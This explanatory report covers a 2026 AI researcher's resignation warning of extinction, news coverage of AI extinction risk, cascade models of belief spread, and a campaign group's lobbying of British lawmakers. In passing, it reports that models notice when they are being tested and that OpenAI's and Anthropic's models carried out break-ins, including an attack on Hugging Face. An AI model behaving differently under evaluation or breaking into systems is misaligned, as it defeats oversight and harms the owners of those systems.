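| Person | Left | Stated reason | Views on X | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, May 2023 | To speak freely about AI's dangers | None given; he spoke to a newspaper | Independent warnings |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI, May 2024 | No public complaint about safety | None given | Co-founded the AI company Safe Superintelligence |
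| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Products had come before safety | 6.1 million | Joined Anthropic |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | A world "in peril" from several crises | About 1 million in 48 hours | Poetry |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | A reckless race to superintelligence | Over 100 million within days | Left the industry, hoping to inform the public |

Leike and Sutskever both left one AI company and went on to work at another. Similarly, a group of OpenAI employees quit and founded Anthropic in 2021 to build AI more carefully. Such exits can make a company's critics more credible, but they have also added competitors to the race to build AI. Unlike Leike and Sutskever, Coxon said he was leaving the industry.

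### Coxon's post and the days after it

Late on Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning. He was 27 and had spent three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text. He was almost unknown outside the two companies. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter on AI, the announcement was his first post on X, so he had no following there to spread it.

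He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that this was not a marketing stunt. He blamed both companies. He thought many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake, while those at Anthropic had, but believed that nobody else would act responsibly, so they had to get there first. In his harshest line, quoted by NDTV, he called this a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (its office chat). He argued that rushing to solve alignment would make sense only for someone extraordinarily confident that there was no better course. He urged researchers at the companies to call for different conditions instead of carrying on because "it's happening anyway".

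According to Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI*, Coxon had already told the *Wall Street Journal* that colleagues commonly used words such as "crunch time" and "endgame", and that events could slip beyond human control by the end of 2027. He also said that executives and senior researchers were more frightened in private than in public. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* points out that nobody can independently verify this last claim.

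His criticism was narrower than many headlines implied. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) stressed that he had called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, not fake. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Axios, 2026) reports that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of competitors. He expected that it would have to cut corners if the race continued. The word "whistleblower" is slightly misleading, since he revealed no hidden wrongdoing. He did describe the work, and said that models now notice when people are testing them, which makes Bostrom's treacherous turn easier to imagine.

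Within a day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10%. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence, and was not clearly on track to find one.

Samuel Marks, who leads a different safety team at Anthropic, joined in, writing that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reported this remark and Marks's description of current alignment techniques as ways to nudge AI towards better behaviour. Marks said developers carry on anyway because of the race, as Coxon had, and because of "commercial incentives" (quoted by Common Dreams). Joe Benton, a third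 safety researcher at the company, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". By then politicians in the United States and Britain were also responding.

The replies confirm that some people at Anthropic, including people in charge of safety, seriously fear extinction. They don't confirm Coxon's date of the end of the decade, about four years away, since Hubinger's estimate covered ten years. The views of three colleagues from safety teams also don't show what most people building AI think. Nolan notes that Hubinger's figure is close to the 10% median for one question in the 2022 AI Impacts survey. But that question had no ten-year limit, so Hubinger is considerably more worried than the typical respondent was.

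### Doubts about the messenger

Coxon told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees must stay six before any shares vest, so he left with none. This counts against the obvious suspicion that he was motivated by money, which arose because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Leaving before his shares vested was a real sacrifice, though he did not say how much they might have been worth. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so if he expected his warning to slow the industry, he was probably acting against that interest too.

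Some critics ignored Coxon's argument and attacked him over his account data and personal history. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who has long worked towards AGI, made a more substantial objection in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (Goertzel, 2026). He reported that Coxon had been a fellow in 2021 at Newspeak House, a London college for political technology that had reportedly received money from effective altruist funds. The following year, Coxon reportedly received a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. Goertzel took that figure from a research group's reading of the foundation's filings and admits that it now amounts to online gossip. He concludes that Coxon worried about AI before he built it and deliberately chose when to speak out.

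If the history is right, it contradicts the story that he was an ordinary programmer shocked into quitting by his own work. It is also a reason to be careful with his impressions, because someone who expects recklessness may see it more easily. But it doesn't cast doubt on the part of his account that colleagues confirmed, and Goertzel himself thinks the fear is sincere.

Others thought the publicity had been coordinated. *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), an investigation for the student newspaper *The Stanford Review*, alleged that effective altruists had planned in advance to win public support for a government-enforced slowdown. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, gives a more modest account. Coxon had arranged the newspaper exclusive, and Lambert suspects that Coxon also told safety groups in advance and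 asked them to spread the post. Kokotajlo's appearance on Joe Rogan's popular podcast came out the same day. Lambert calls this "opportunistic media coordination" and normal practice, and thinks nobody involved knew how far the post would go. He believes Coxon is sincere, even though he himself considers extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing.

The journalist Emily Forlini (2026) argued that Coxon had failed to answer the most important question, which was what the public should do. He appealed to researchers, who could resign or demand changes, but a reader with no job at an AI company could do little except be afraid or call a politician.

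Days after the post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for companies to develop the most advanced AI at a slower, more controlled pace. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed him. Amodei later made clear that he opposed a general pause. His call for a slowdown was the most important statement to follow the resignation because he ran the company that Coxon had just accused of racing.

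But it is hard to say that the resignation caused it. Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause in June, Amodei had signed the employees' statement in July, and Pachocki of OpenAI had publicly supported slower development two days before Coxon's post. The post may have affected when Amodei spoke more than what he thought. The companies were also still developing new models. On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters that it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model.

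### What 10% means inside a lab and outside it

Hubinger's estimate would have surprised few of his colleagues, who had heard such numbers for years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* explains that inside a lab a p(doom) of 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a technology without precedent. There are no past cases from which to calculate the risk, so the number expresses one person's degree of belief. A researcher might say 10% one month and 15% the next, after a worrying experiment.

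Most people face risks of that size, if at all, in settings where someone has counted how often things go wrong. Axios describes a hypothetical in which Boeing's head of safety tells passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that the company doesn't know how to make it safe. Passengers who heard this would want to know why anyone was building the aircraft.

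For a decision that people can make only once, a vague 10% counts for as much as a precise one, so the public did not simply misunderstand. If a researcher thinks the true risk is equally likely to be zero or 20%, the average is 10%. A sensible passenger would avoid an aircraft with those odds just as firmly as one with a known 10% failure rate. If anything, the vagueness is a reason to wait, because more research might show which of the two figures is right.

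The deeper disagreement is about what the risk should be compared with. Many researchers at the frontier developers think the technology will be built whatever they do, perhaps by more reckless people. To use invented numbers, if the risk is 12% without Anthropic and 10% with it, then working there makes everyone safer. But if governments and companies could agree to stop, the alternative would carry a risk much closer to zero, and the same job would look like contributing to the danger. Coxon complained that his colleagues had ruled out such an agreement too quickly. Paul Christiano expects humanity to lose control permanently if anyone builds superintelligence without much better alignment, but he chose to work from the inside, joining OpenAI's board and its safety committee the day after Coxon's post.

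Headlines also put Hinton's estimate of the chance of extinction beside Amodei's estimate of the chance that things go "really, really badly", which could include a disaster that most people survive. Lambert thinks it is useless to estimate the chance of annihilation, but worth debating the chance of AI-assisted attacks on power grids or the release of a pathogen.

### Why this post and not the earlier ones

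Coxon's post had over 150 million views by 10 September, about 25 times as many as Leike's. The Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported that his posts had reached more than 100 million people overnight, but X counts views, and one person can account for several. Even allowing generously for repeat views, Coxon's post reached far more people than Leike's. His argument was not new, since Lichtenberg counts at least four earlier warnings since 2023, most from people far better known.

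Lambert's simplest explanation is that fear sells. It does, but Hinton's and Sharma's warnings were frightening too, so fear alone can't explain why this one did so much better. A good explanation has to involve something that had changed by September 2026.

The support of colleagues was one such change. None of the earlier exits in Lichtenberg's comparison had comparable support, and Axios wrote that the warning became "vastly more explosive" once Hubinger backed it. A departing employee is much harder to dismiss as bitter when the person in charge of the problem agrees. Hubinger also gave a number, which made an easy headline. But he was replying to a post that was already spreading, so his support explains its later growth better than its initial spread.

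The summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models are another possible explanation. Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which the incidents then dried out. Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, also attributes the reach of Coxon's message to the news that followed the attack on Hugging Face. Sharma, who resigned before the incidents, got only about 1 million views, which fits this explanation. The employees' statement fits less well, because it came only a week after OpenAI's disclosure and still had far less effect than one resignation in September. The incidents probably made people more willing to believe a warning without determining which warning they would notice.

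Faster progress in AI also helps explain why Coxon's resignation was received differently from Leike's. When Hinton left Google, ChatGPT was about five months old and most coverage was full of wonder. By 2026 it was much easier to imagine a machine outdoing human experts. Lambert mentions OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, a famous problem about the motion of fluids, as one reason people outside the industry had begun to think they should care. But AI did not change enough between late July and early September to explain why Coxon's resignation did so much better than the employees' statement.

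Lichtenberg puts most weight on anger over data centres, the large buildings that house AI companies' computers. Polls from Heatmap, Echelon Insights and Gallup found that American opinion shifted in February and March 2026 from an even three-way split to majority opposition. In a later Reuters/Ipsos poll, 64% said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Gallup and the Economist/YouGov both found that at least 71% opposed having one nearby, which made data centres less popular than nuclear plants. Local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter. Even the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction.

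People who already resent an industry are probably more willing to hear that it is dangerous. But none of these pollsters asked whether people had read Coxon's post, or whether opponents of data centres were more likely to share it. Those opponents complained mostly about bills and land. Sharma's letter appeared just as opinion was turning and got comparatively little attention, and the employees' statement appeared well after the turn. Coxon also got prominent coverage in India, where few readers can have been worried about American electricity prices. The backlash better explains why American politicians reacted so fast. They knew that many voters already wanted the companies restrained.

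So several things had made a large reaction more likely, but none of them explains why it came to this post on this day. That may have been chance. For example, an influential account might have shared the post at a busy hour, and X's software might then have shown it to more people because others had already reacted to it. A 2006 study by Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts found evidence that popularity can work like this. Over 14,000 participants, divided into separate groups, chose among 48 unknown songs. When people could see how often others in their group had downloaded each song, the hits became bigger and harder to predict, and the same song could do well in one group and badly in another. Quality still mattered, since the best songs rarely did terribly and the worst rarely did well.

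### How copying can settle on the wrong answer

The information cascade model shows how much can depend on who happens to go first. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch set out a standard version in 1992. In an example applied to warnings, people decide one after another whether to take a warning seriously. Each has a private piece of evidence, such as a conversation with an expert friend, that points to the right answer two times in three. Each also sees what everyone before them chose, but not why. They weigh all this sensibly and toss a coin if the evidence is exactly balanced.

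The first person has only the private evidence and follows it. The second follows their own evidence if it agrees with the first person's choice, and otherwise tosses a coin. That gives three possible results for the first two people:

- Both choose correctly: 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9.
- Both choose wrongly: 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9.
- They choose differently: the remaining 2/9.

Suppose the first two people have both chosen to take the warning seriously, but the third person's own evidence suggests it is nonsense. The two matching choices favour the warning by odds of 5 to 2, because two people are more likely to agree on a right answer than on a wrong one by that ratio. The third person's evidence counts against it by 2 to 1. Combined, the odds are still 5 to 4 in favour, so the third person goes along with the others. The fourth person knows this, so learns nothing from the third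 choice and does the same, as does everyone afterwards. If the first two choose differently, their choices cancel out and the process starts again with the next two people.

The wrong choice therefore takes over with probability 2/9 ÷ (1 − 2/9), which is 2/7, or about 29%. A person acting alone would be wrong 33% of the time, so a crowd of a million does only slightly better than one of its members. If just 101 people decided separately and then voted, the majority would be wrong less than once in a thousand times. The crowd does worse than these voters because, after the first few choices, people's behaviour no longer reveals the evidence each of them has.

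Such a cascade is also fragile. If someone publishes one more piece of evidence against the warning, as reliable as each person's private evidence, the odds drop from 5:2 to 5:4. The next person with private doubts will then act on them. This is one way a huge crowd can quickly change its mind over a small piece of evidence.

The model fits Coxon's case only partly. People share posts they disagree with, and viewing a post on X isn't a decision to believe it. Hubinger, Marks and Benton also had their own knowledge of Anthropic, so their statements added evidence about what people there think, though less than three unconnected witnesses would have added. The lesson still holds for nearly everyone else. Coxon's post contained no more evidence about AI after 150 million views than it did after one. The size of a warning's audience is not evidence for or against the warning, so the small audience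 for Sharma's letter doesn't count against it.

In 1999 the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described another mechanism, the availability cascade. People tend to judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind, so a claim they keep hearing starts to seem more plausible. More people then repeat it, which makes it seem more plausible still. Repetition alone is enough to spread the claim, whereas people in the earlier model reason carefully from what others do. Lichtenberg stresses that this process can amplify a true warning just as easily as a false one.

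Kuran and Sunstein also noted that people may go along with a popular belief to protect their reputations, and that activists can start these cascades on purpose. Coxon's newspaper exclusive fits that description, as does most ordinary publicity. His opponents may also have helped spread the idea of human extinction. Gizmodo's *AI Doomlord Jacob Coxon’s Media Tour Has Begun*, for example, makes fun of him but also brings the idea to other readers.

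## How news organisations report extinction warnings

Jacob Coxon's resignation spread first on X, but it "soon dominated headlines and cable news", according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). Extinction is an awkward subject for reporters because they mostly cover things that have happened. They can report only that someone expects or fears it, so it matters a great deal whom they quote and how accurately.

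### What turns a warning into a story

In 1965 the peace researchers Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge listed twelve factors that make an event more likely to become news, such as bad consequences or the involvement of powerful people. Journalism scholars call these factors news values. Galtung and Ruge also predicted that journalists would emphasise whatever had made an event newsworthy, and that this would happen again each time the story passed to someone else.

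A warning about extinction usually needs a named authority to get into the news, because a reporter can easily check that Geoffrey Hinton thinks a superintelligence might kill people, but not whether it would. Conflict, such as the authority resigning or contradicting an employer, gives an editor a reason to run the story that day. The stakes are as high as they can be, and readers need no background to understand them. A number, such as a 10% chance, fits in a headline and makes a vague fear look measured. A familiar image, often from a film, helps people picture a danger that nobody has seen.

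Journalists have relied on rather few experts. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites an earlier study of thirty years of American and British coverage, in which the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70% of the media space. Experts from industry got more coverage than academics, and only 6% of the experts were women. The reporters are a small group too. Of the 3,098 articles on AI in another study, which covered four outlets over eleven years, the journalist Cade Metz wrote more than 200. With so few people involved, one eminent scientist who changes sides, as Hinton did in 2023, can noticeably change the coverage.

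### From *TIME* to the White House in a day

The pause letter came out on 29 March 2023, and *TIME* published a reply that evening, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (Yudkowsky, 2023). Yudkowsky respected the signers but thought the letter understated the danger. If anyone built a superhumanly smart AI in anything like present conditions, he believed the most likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He wanted governments to enforce a worldwide halt to large training runs, with airstrikes on data centres if necessary, even at some risk of nuclear war.

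Yudkowsky's article in *TIME* had most of what an editor could want. The magazine introduced him as someone widely regarded as a founder of his field. He unexpectedly criticised a letter that was already the day's big AI story for being too mild. He gave no percentage for the risk, but his warning that "everyone" would die served the same purpose. The article lacked the familiar image, which other people soon supplied.

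The next day Karine Jean-Pierre, the White House press secretary, took questions on asylum, the budget, a school shooting in Nashville and whether President Biden would throw the first pitch at a baseball game. When Peter Doocy of Fox News asked about the pause letter, she replied that the administration had already published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Doocy then quoted an expert as saying that without an indefinite pause, "literally everyone on Earth will die", and asked, "Would you agree that does not sound good?"

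People in the room laughed, and so did Jean-Pierre, who told Doocy that his delivery was "quite something". Doocy asked, "It sounds crazy, but is it?" She answered that there was a "comprehensive process" in place, a phrase she used five times during the exchange. Doocy finally asked whether Biden worried that AI could become self-aware, and she thanked him for the drama and moved on.

Yudkowsky's claim had changed by the time Doocy repeated it. Yudkowsky had described what would probably happen if somebody built a superhumanly smart AI under current conditions. In Doocy's version, everyone would die unless development paused indefinitely, which leaves out the possibility that nobody manages to build such a system. Yudkowsky might not have minded, since he thought only a halt would be enough. Doocy's version also omitted the airstrikes, probably the hardest part for any government to accept.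 The question about self-awareness added the idea of a machine waking up, as in films like *The Terminator*, though the danger Yudkowsky described doesn't depend on a machine being aware of anything.

The laughter is easy to overinterpret, because Doocy had set up a joke with his deadpan understatement and Jean-Pierre's reply was about the way he asked. Still, she evidently felt free to laugh and not answer, which a press secretary would be unlikely to do if asked about a leaking nuclear reactor.

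News outlets then covered the exchange itself. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* quoted Yudkowsky's sentence in full, with its conditions, and reported that the National Security Council had not commented after more than 24 hours. In *The Independent*, Asher's (2023) *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks if AI development means* put the laughter in the headline. Mediaite's *Fox’s Peter Doocy Cracks Up Briefing Room* described a "looming robot apocalypse" and gave the wrong day for the briefing. Business Insider presented the *TIME* article as the latest warning from a researcher who had been giving them for over twenty years. Galtung and Ruge's prediction fits Mediaite's story well but fits the Fox News story badly, since its reporter restored the qualifications that Doocy had dropped.

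Some people who shared Yudkowsky's fears were appalled. A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a copy of the article on a forum for effective altruists, compared the clip with *Don't Look Up*, a 2021 film in which television presenters joke with astronomers who have found a comet heading for Earth. The comments also include the more hopeful view that things were going a bit better than Yudkowsky had expected a month earlier. Both reactions were reasonable, since his claim had reached the White House in a day but had been treated as a joke.

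### The tone in September 2026

Three and a half years later, journalists were treating the same claim far more seriously. SEJ's *AI Could Possibly End Humanity. How Are Humans Supposed to Process That?* (2026), an item in the news digest of the Society of Environmental Journalists, lists a bioweapon, a drone war and a nuclear bomb as possible means, as well as a slower route in which AI hoards the world's resources until people lack food, housing or medicine. Doocy had asked whether the idea was crazy, but the writer of this headline assumed that it wasn't and asked how people should cope with it. Zeteo, a news site, featured nine experts under a headline that AI "could kill us all very soon".

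Coxon's story had an insider's authority, a quarrel with two employers, the threat of human extinction and a date. In *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction*, Davila Montenegro (2026) pointed out that Coxon had said AI "could" kill everyone by the end of the decade, and worried that people would repeat this as a deadline. A prediction that AI will cause human extinction by 2030 combines four claims, each of which needs its own argument: that dangerous AI will exist by then, that somebody will deploy it, that it will defeat the safeguards and that it will then eliminate humanity.

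In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) objected to the choice of experts, arguing that most predictions by people in AI have been wrong and that working in the industry makes them less reliable commentators. In *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, Bode (2026) accused the press of falsely telling the public that software had gained human-level awareness and was about to kill everybody. This accusation is too harsh for SEJ's and Zeteo's headlines, which both include the word "could" and do not mention awareness.

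In *Who should we believe on the AI apocalypse?*, published in *The Irish Times*, Linehan (2026) made the milder complaint that media coverage leaves people "uncomfortably short on answers". This complaint is harder to dismiss, because a list of nine worried experts gives readers little help in judging whether the experts are right.

### What researchers have counted

A few headlines can't establish the tone of a whole month's coverage. Content analysis is more systematic, because researchers sort thousands of articles into categories and count them. Software now does most of the sorting, and people check a sample. Six such studies cover parts of the period since 2018, but none goes beyond October 2024.

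Only one of the six studies gives a figure for extinction. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used the language model GPT-4o to list every harm that an article attributed to AI and assign each to a category. Its existential category includes human extinction, loss of control and AI whose aims conflict with human interests. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), by the same researchers, covers six countries and uses a different classification, which puts extinction in the same category as ordinary malfunctions.

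The other four asked different questions:

- Ryazanov and colleagues used software that recognises standard situations in a sentence, such as a warning with a speaker and a topic, and compared the six months before ChatGPT's launch with the six months after.
- Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, asked two language models for the moral of each news story, and checked whether it urged caution or praised innovation.
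- Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, looked for clusters of related words in newspapers and 1.39 million tweets, and interviewed AI professionals about them in 57 sessions.
- Xian, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Landscape of Generative AI in Global News*, sorted articles by topic and by whether their tone was positive, neutral or negative.

| Study | News sample | Period | Share on extinction or loss of control | Share on other harms |
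|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | 16,312 articles that name a harm | January 2022 to October 2024 | 7.24% | Societal 50.6%, legal and rights 32.9%, cognitive 14.2%, unsafe content 8.3%, environmental 1.9% |
| Allaham and colleagues, six countries | 12,385 articles that name a harm | January 2022 to October 2024 | No separate figure | By country: socioeconomic and environmental 25–45%, malicious use 31–39% |
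| Ryazanov and colleagues | 5,846 articles from 18 popular free sites | May 2022 to May 2023 | Not measured | Danger of any kind: 37.7% before ChatGPT, 44.8% after |
| Piper and Pearman | 8,924 articles on AI from 12 outlets | January 2022 to September 2024 | Not measured | Not measured by type of harm |
| Anthis and colleagues | 371,312 newspaper articles | January 2018 to June 2024 | Theme found, no share given | Themes found, no shares given |
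| Xian and colleagues | 24,827 articles on generative AI | January 2018 to November 2023 | Not measured | Regulation and security as a topic: 16% |

The 7.24% comes to about 1,180 articles. The percentage covers only articles that named a harm. Of all 42,853 AI articles that Allaham and colleagues retrieved, about 2.8% mentioned an existential risk. Among the articles that named a harm, economic harms such as lost jobs appeared in 25.3%, about three and a half times as many as existential risks. Existential risks appeared in nearly four times as many articles as environmental damage. An article can name several harms, so the shares overlap.

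These figures are less precise than they look. In a test on 1,060 harms, GPT-4o put about 15% in a plainly wrong category. The researchers could retrieve the text of only about a quarter of the articles they identified, partly because of paywalls, so their sample over-represents free news sites.

Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risks in 9.1% of articles, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning ones. In the six-country study's American coverage of AI safety and failures, Allaham and colleagues found that right-leaning outlets stressed mass harm or extinction, while left-leaning ones stressed unreliable products, such as a chatbot with guardrails that users could easily break. They give examples of this difference but no counts, and only about 460 of their 7,893 American articles came from right-leaning outlets. The two studies also share a news archive, a period and a research team,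 so one can't independently confirm the other.

Ryazanov and colleagues found that the amount of coverage changed much more than its content. They report tenfold growth after ChatGPT in their abstract, but their monthly averages, 132 articles before and 842 after, give a little over sixfold. Multiplying those averages by the shares in the table shows that articles mentioning some danger rose from about 50 a month to about 377. A regular reader would have seen many more of these articles even if their share of coverage had stayed the same. Some of the growth may come from the researchers' use of Google to find articles, since it may favour recent pages.

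Two people also read 400 of the sentences about danger. Before ChatGPT's release, AI was the source of the danger in about a third of them, and afterwards in about two thirds. Much of the increase came from fraud and other specific abuses. Broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% of the sentences by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. Some of those threats may have been about extinction, but nobody counted these separately. The sample ends on 31 May 2023, a day after the one-sentence statement on extinction, so it misses nearly all the coverage of that statement.

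Xian and colleagues seem to contradict this, since they classified 66% of articles as neutral and 28% as positive, leaving only about 6% negative. Part of the explanation is that about 12% of their articles came from PR Newswire and Business Wire, which distribute companies' press releases. Their software was also trained to classify tone using tweets, and it can easily label a sober report about a terrible danger as neutral.

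North American newspapers were more cautious about AI than those in China, India and the Middle East. Piper and Pearman put the gap at 15.1 percentage points, but it shrank to 5.0 when they adjusted for the more negative tone of North American news. The models rated 33.1% of North American articles about AI as negative, compared with 40.8% of articles on other subjects. This suggests that much of the caution is a general habit of North American journalism. However, an article may be negative because its writer is worried about AI, so the adjustment may also remove some real concern. Piper and Pearman's list of cautious words also includes "privacy" and "fairness", so even the full gap is weak evidence of concern about extinction.

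Anthis and colleagues found a cluster in newspapers labelled "X-risk Campaigns" ("X-risk" is short for existential risk). Its closest terms include "doomsday" but also "campaign to stop" and "autonomous weapons", which point at least partly to the campaign against killer robots. The matching cluster on Twitter is closer to the claim about superintelligence, with terms like "take over", "singularity" and "wipe out".

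### Has the press exaggerated extinction or ignored it?

Roughly 93% of the articles that named a harm in the almost three years up to October 2024 did not mention an existential one, and Allaham and colleagues conclude that news organisations cared more about harms people could already see. This is evidence against critics like Bode if they mean that extinction crowds out other subjects. However, extinction probably received much more coverage during some weeks in the spring of 2023, which an average over the whole period can obscure. Nobody has yet published a comparable count for September 2026, when the complaint was loudest.

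The critics may instead mean that individual stories overstate the danger. The studies can't test that, because they record whether an article mentions a harm, not whether it describes the harm accurately. Mediaite's robot apocalypse story counts the same as a careful explainer, and a column that mentions extinction only to make fun of it may count the same too.

People who fear extinction have the opposite complaint, that the media ignored the risk for years. That is too strong for the period after 2014, when Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's warnings made headlines around the world. Studies that Ryazanov and colleagues review date the first large rise in AI coverage to 2014–2016, and several found that journalists mentioned loss of control among the dangers. Anthis and colleagues note that one of these studies, covering thirty years of the *New York Times*, found growing concern about loss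 of control alongside growing hopes for AI in healthcare. Before the rise, journalists reported little on AI of any kind.

The complaint is fairer if it means that coverage was thin. If the articles that Allaham and colleagues could not retrieve resembled the ones they could, the average outlet in their sample mentioned an existential risk about once every two months. The large outlets surely did so more often. But even after ChatGPT, the open letters and the first resignations, most outlets in the sample were hardly covering such risks regularly enough to make the claim mainstream.

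These counts cannot prove that the press got the balance wrong, because the right amount of coverage depends on how likely extinction is. Someone who puts the chance at 10% will find 7% of articles about harm far too few, while someone who considers the idea a fantasy will find 1,180 articles far too many.

### Why the counts can't show cause

ChatGPT's launch may explain why coverage became more alarming, but the pause letter and Hinton's departure from Google came in the same six months. A comparison of before and after can't separate the effects of the three events, and Ryazanov and colleagues say that they don't establish causality. The political difference also has several possible explanations. Right-leaning editors may find extinction more plausible, their readers may click on stories about it more often, or the editors may report more of what Musk says.

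The studies also can't show whether the fellowships that pay some reporters affect the coverage, because none of them records who paid the writer. To find out, a researcher could compare how coverage changed at newsrooms that received a fellow and at similar newsrooms that applied but didn't get one.

Anthis and colleagues suggest one way coverage might have unintended consequences, though they stress that they did not measure any. A campaigner might say that superintelligence is coming and that governments must therefore regulate the industry strictly. As people repeat this, they shorten it to "superintelligence is coming", which may excite investors more than it worries legislators. Anthis and colleagues cite Sam Altman, who has said that Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

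In an experiment published in *Science* in 2017, Gary King, Benjamin Schneer and Ariel White persuaded 48 mostly small American news outlets to publish stories on an agreed subject in one of two weeks, chosen at random. People posted more about the subject on Twitter in the weeks when the stories appeared. Because the timing was random, the researchers could attribute the increase to the stories rather than to events that had prompted both the stories and the posts. The subjects were broad areas of policy, such as immigration and jobs, and did not include warnings of extinction.

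## Campaign groups: videos, books, films and meetings with lawmakers

Campaigners have sponsored videos to get more coverage than editors will give them. They have also taken the warning directly to the people they hope to persuade, protesting outside company offices and asking legislators for half-hour meetings. Most of this is recent. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the movement's donors had spent the previous decade trying to persuade elite institutions and had done little to reach voters.

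Campaigners turned from technical research to persuading the public and lawmakers for several reasons. MIRI no longer expected technical research to succeed in time. Jeffrey Ladish, a former security engineer at Anthropic, founded Palisade Research to study how AI can evade human control, then decided that there was plenty of such research but few people who could explain it. Those who wanted a ban also needed lawmakers' support, because sympathetic engineers could improve a company's safety tests but couldn't pass a law. By 2026, many voters were also more likely to listen because they were angry with AI companies for other reasons.

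When the groups began campaigning, the public was relatively unconcerned about extinction. The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who now work on AI safety, found that people ranked existential risk last among possible worries about AI, below lost jobs and the effect on human relationships.

### ControlAI's meetings with British lawmakers

ControlAI, a British non-profit, is the clearest example of the new approach. Its founder, Andrea Miotti (2026), argues that countries will not spend money and diplomatic effort on preventing superintelligence unless their leaders are convinced that it could cause human extinction. So the group starts by trying to convince legislators, one at a time. Its long-term goal is a coalition of countries that treats superintelligence like nuclear weapons, with inspections and sanctions.

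In May 2026, two allies of ControlAI, lgonza and a co-author, assessed this work in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* They wrote that the group began in December 2024 with no contacts in Parliament and about three staff for the job. The staff emailed politicians who had never heard of them and asked for a meeting, where they explained the danger and asked the politician to sign a short public statement. Later they asked those who had signed to speak out, and then to act in Parliament, such as by securing a debate or proposing an amendment.

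The statement is cautious. It begins by noting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction a global priority. It praises specialised AI for science and medicine, says that superintelligence "would compromise national and global security", and asks the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful systems. Signatories accept that experts are worried, but they don't have to say that they expect extinction themselves or want a ban. ControlAI says that it informs lawmakers "without mincing words", and it may do so in meetings, but the statement they sign is much milder.

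ControlAI's *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes how the group's staff moved on to arguing for a ban as parliamentarians came to understand the issue.

Supporters can have quite different aims. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign in public, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would mean the government recognising superintelligence as a security threat, but also serious investment in Britain's own AI.

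### How the group's figures hold up

ControlAI says that about half of the British lawmakers it briefs go on to support the campaign. According to lgonza, the figure is 48.5%, excluding politicians who already supported the cause or who signed without a meeting. Nobody outside the group can check this, because MPs don't have to disclose such meetings. The figure is also a poor guide to Parliament as a whole, since politicians who agree to a half-hour meeting on superintelligence are probably more curious about it than those who ignore the invitation.

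The coalition is easier to verify because the names are public. They include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI. According to Miotti's summary, ControlAI had over 110 supporters at the start of 2026. By 5 May there were 125, of whom 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the two houses, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. There had been a little over 160 meetings by then. At a success rate of 48.5%, those meetings would produce about 78 supporters, so around 45 people must have signed some other way, for example by email.

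lgonza calculates that ControlAI has won over 8.9% of all parliamentarians. This seems to divide all 125 supporters by the membership of Westminster alone. The 93 who actually sit there make up about 6%.

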